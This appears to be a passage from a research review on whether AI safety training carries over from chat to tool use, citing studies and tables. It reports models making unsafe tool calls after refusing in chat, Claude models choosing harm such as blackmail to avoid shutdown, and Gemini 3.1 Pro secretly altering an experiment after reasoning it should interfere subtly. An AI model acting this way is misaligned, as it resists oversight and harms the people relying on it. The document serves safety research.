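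The scoring makes some of these cases look worse than they are. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that opened sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that opened the records, realised the request was improper and declined would score the same as one that exported them and then claimed to have refused. Still, safe behaviour with tools depended heavily on how the system prompt was worded, which changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model.

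Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured more directly whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, one for chat without tools and others for a model with tools, and checked the tool calls against 20 fixed rules. Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on about 150 of those when it had tools. The last column below, calculated from their published totals, gives the rate of unsafe calls for requests that the model had not refused in chat. All figures are percentages.

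| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

In every model, requests refused in chat led to fewer unsafe calls than other requests. The refusals may have partly carried over to tool use, or the refused requests may have been more obviously harmful. The difference was small for Qwen. It refused almost as often in chat as Llama did, but its refusals were much less likely to hold when it had tools. Chat scores alone would not have shown this gap. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

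The tool prompts also named specific tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention any, so part of the gap between the versions may come from the wording rather than the presence of tools.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found a direction in the hidden states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is linked to refusal. Tool prompts lowered the state's value along this direction in four of the five models, and a lower value predicted an unsafe call in all five. This resembles the context state in Jang and colleagues' experiments, but correcting it worked less well. Restoring the value from the chat version prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

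Other results show lessons transferring across this boundary. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), finetuning on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers reduced harmful tool calls in some models without affecting the harmless behaviour tested, but in Llama-3.2-3B it also reduced harmless calls. Each result comes from a single run. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using only 55 file-system tasks, then tested them on eight other kinds of tool, such as databases and shopping sites. Attacks succeeded 41–63% of the time without a defence and 16–34% with one existing defence, and the paper's own method did better than that in nearly every setting. The benefit therefore carried over to unfamiliar tools, but some of the defences used stored examples instead of further training, which makes them weaker evidence about what weights learn.

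### Why some safety training carried over

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that one of the company's own models had become misaligned more broadly after learning to cheat on its training tasks. Safety training on chat prompts improved its behaviour in chat, but the misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes chose to do serious harm in fictional agentic dilemmas, for example to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether another part of training had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. To learn what helps, they finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example and measured how often it chose harm in three test dilemmas.

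| Further training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model avoids the harmful choice | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with answers that reason about ethics | 3% |
| Chats advising users about the users' own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same chats without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

The content of the answers mattered more for transfer than how closely the examples resembled the test. Training on 10,000 of the dilemmas most like the test achieved little when they showed only the right choice. The advice chats worked with only 3 million tokens, even though they involved no tools and put the user rather than the model in the dilemma. In the final rewrite of the answers, Claude revised each one to fit the constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Leaving out this step removed nearly all of the benefit.

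Form still mattered somewhat. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat training produced a small but significant gain on the agentic tests, although the model never needed the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

Training on dilemmas close to the test can also remove the evidence of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never chose blackmail in the original evaluation, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Anthropic made all these measurements on its own models, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

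In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated one reason why examples alone may teach the wrong lesson. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then finetuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were compatible with both values, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised.

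They then applied the method to agentic dilemmas, training models first on documents about principles of conduct and then on single-turn chats. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. As with the hidden cities, what the models learned generalised further when training could connect it to a concept they already had.

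Good results on these tests don't show how a model will behave in situations the tests leave out. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures after Anthropic's models had improved on the original dilemmas. In simulated workplaces, models from several companies helped conceal fraud or interfered with research they objected to. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in 200 runs. Because the researchers searched for failures and tuned this scenario on a few models, including Gemini, the figures can't rank the models or show how often such things would happen in real use, but they do support the claim that a small set of tests can miss serious misconduct.

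### Stated beliefs and beliefs that guide action

Testers often ask a model what it believes or how it would behave, but the answers are informative only if the same beliefs guide its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap between beliefs and actions in gpt-oss-20b, which had to find a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The gap is the value of the best action, given those beliefs, minus the value of the action the model took.

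Suppose the model is 80% sure that it is in a place where moving right is worth 3 and moving up is worth 1. It gives the other 20% to a place where right is worth 0 and up is worth 2. On average, moving right is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and moving up is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the model moves up, the gap between its move and the better one is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. However, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's immediate moves and 45% of its moves after reasoning, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the measured gap therefore probably reflects errors in these estimates rather than actions at odds with beliefs. Three failures that the researchers describe are clearer examples of such actions, because the model correctly reported that a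 wall blocked the way and moved into it anyway.

Kutasov and colleagues found a related split in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The models answered questions about values differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think", and the split remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who asks only about Claude may therefore learn what information the model has about a character rather than which values will guide its behavior.

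One objection is that people are inconsistent too. They misjudge probabilities, and their answers change with the framing of a question, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, make this point and propose a fairer test. They treat a belief as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 that each answer reflects with some noise. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

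logit P(yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*), where logit(*q*) = log(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

The numbers *a* and *b* are fixed for each kind of question, and *z* changes with the case. Models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some of the answers were used to infer *z*, which was then used to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, this single number ranked held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, and it also worked for question types and subjects not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. The result for capable models is good evidence that at least some of what a model says is connected to what it decides. But the relevant information was always in the prompt, and every decision was a text answer, so the study doesn't test whether a value that a model learned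 in chat governs its tool calls.

The fact that humans are also inconsistent offers limited reassurance about models, because institutions have adapted to human inconsistency. A hospital relies on many doctors with different blind spots, who can catch one another's mistakes. If it used many copies of one model and the training failed in one copy for a certain way of making a request, it would probably fail in all of them.

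### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

Developers sometimes train a model to forget information, such as private details or knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. They then test it with questions and count wrong answers or refusals as success. These results can mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that those questions no longer elicit it. The experiments on facts include many cases where a model showed knowledge on one kind of question but not another, such as models that could choose a name but not write it out.

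Uneven transfer is a bigger problem when removing knowledge from a model than when adding it. Training that adds knowledge for 90% of the forms a request can take is still useful for those forms, but removal that works for 90% fails once someone finds a form it missed. Testers therefore need to try many forms and compare the model with one that never learned the material. Even then, they can show only that they did not find a way to elicit the knowledge.

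### Whether written reasoning closes the gaps

Current models usually reason in writing before they act, which helps with many tasks they fail without reasoning first, including two-hop questions. A model about to open a patient's record could write down the privacy rule and apply it, even if training had linked that rule only to chat.

Reasoning can help a lesson transfer from chat to agentic tasks, but how well it does so depends on the model and the amount of training. Okcu and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Li and colleagues trained models on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents about principles. Harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 14% in Qwen3-32B but only from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B. With far more of this training, Qwen3-32B did about as well as it did with the documents.

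Reasoning helps only if the relevant consideration comes up. If a model doesn't identify a request as wrong, nothing prompts it to recall a rule against the request, just as nothing prompted the model advising the hiker to look up dialysis. Reasoning can also lead a model into misconduct. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded in its written reasoning that open resistance would fail and that it should interfere subtly.

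### Weak integration as protection

Some failures of transfer may make models safer. If a model can't combine scattered facts from training without writing out the steps, it can't easily work out in secret that it is being tested, or reconstruct dangerous knowledge that developers removed from its training text. Overseers who read its reasoning would see any such inference. On this view, research that improves integration could remove a useful safeguard.

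The objection is reasonable for inferences that models make from training documents without written steps, but the safeguard is limited. It doesn't apply to information in the prompt, which models use flexibly. In 12 of its 20 runs in the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, apparently because of clues in the preceding text. The safeguard is also weakening, because newer models answer many more two-hop questions without written steps, and a model trained on scattered distances to an unnamed city can already identify the city. Developers can't choose which inferences fail, so a model that can't connect two facts about its situation may also fail to connect a safety rule with a case it applies to.

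### When dispositions spread too far

Dispositions may spread more readily than facts, in which case the experiments on facts make conduct look more fragile than it is. The cheese experiment and emergent misalignment both suggest this. So does *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), which trained models on reactions that implied a positive or negative belief about their own worth, competence or connection to others. For each of the three beliefs, models trained on the negative version were 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to expect bad treatment than models trained on the positive version. This held in all three model families.

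But if dispositions spread easily, so do unwanted ones, and developers need to know where a lesson will go. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well anyone can predict this. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty and power-seeking, and strengthened one at a time in three models with 9 to 120 billion weights. They used four methods: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, finetuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. After each run, another model scored answers from 0 to 100 on every trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

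S(A → B) = z_B(after) − z_B(before),

where z_B is the average of logit((score + 0.5)/101) over the test questions for B, divided by the standard deviation of those values. A spillover of 1 is thus a shift of one standard deviation in a trait that nobody was trying to change.

On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of the shifts were unwelcome. Finetuning models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84), although cooperative people tend to be kinder. Finetuning models to claim sentience increased their tendency towards self-preservation (+1.10). Both effects appeared in all three models.

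The researchers then compared ways of predicting the spillover from finetuning. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when a method orders all the effects correctly and 0 when its order is unrelated to the real one.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same finetuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
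| The average side effect of teaching the other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Finetuning on examples chosen to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | about 0.24 |
| The opposite effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Even the best method accounts for only about half of the variation in rank (0.71² ≈ 0.50), and Claude's forecasts account for about an eighth. The score for average side effects shows that much of the spillover had little to do with the trait being taught. In Qwen3.5-9B, finetuning tended to move the model back towards its state before post-training, whatever the examples were about. Some of what looks like dispositions spreading may therefore be the model losing what it learned in post-training.

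The comparison between methods isn't entirely fair, because Claude saw no results from any training run, while the more successful methods used measurements from closely related runs. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so chance differences between runs limit how well any method could do. Their examples never expressed one trait in isolation, so some of the spillover could come from the examples' content rather than from how the models generalised. A single judge model scored everything, though a second judge largely agreed with it. Larger models or much longer training might give different results.

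For developers, the most useful finding may be that similar finetuning had similar side effects in different models. They could try new training data on a small model and look for unwelcome changes before using it on a large one. But side effects from reinforcement learning correlated with those from finetuning at only 0.42, so a trial with one method would often mislead a developer who planned to use the other.

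### Narrowness or unpredictability

Narrow transfer is not a warning sign in itself, because broader transfer is sometimes worse. For example, cooperation training can make a model help more with harmful requests, and emergent misalignment is another case of harmful broad transfer. Developers can also manage narrow transfer when they know about it. If a model refuses harmful requests in chat but not when it uses tools, its developer can withhold the tools, add a separate check on tool calls, or train on more varied examples. Developers may even want narrow transfer, such as when a correction should change one fact and leave the rest alone.

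Unpredictability is the better warning sign because it covers failures of both kinds. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused equally often in chat but behaved very differently with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 learned little from dilemmas that closely resembled the test and a great deal from advice chats that looked nothing like it. In each case, the most obvious evidence for developers to rely on, a good score or a close resemblance to the test, was misleading. Cases like these support the argument from uneven transfer better than reversal or two-hop failures do, because those failures show that training can have unexpected effects on a model's factual knowledge, but not how often it will have unexpected effects on the model's behavior.

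Narrow transfer still matters because it is one of the most common ways predictions fail, and testers can detect it with the same matched prompts that Gupta and colleagues used. Predictability isn't enough for safety, since a model can be predictably harmful, but developers can measure it. Before training, they can write down how they expect the model's behavior to change in settings the training data doesn't cover, and afterwards they can score those predictions. A useful minimum would be for the predictions to be more accurate than assuming that the new data will have the same side effects as any other finetuning.
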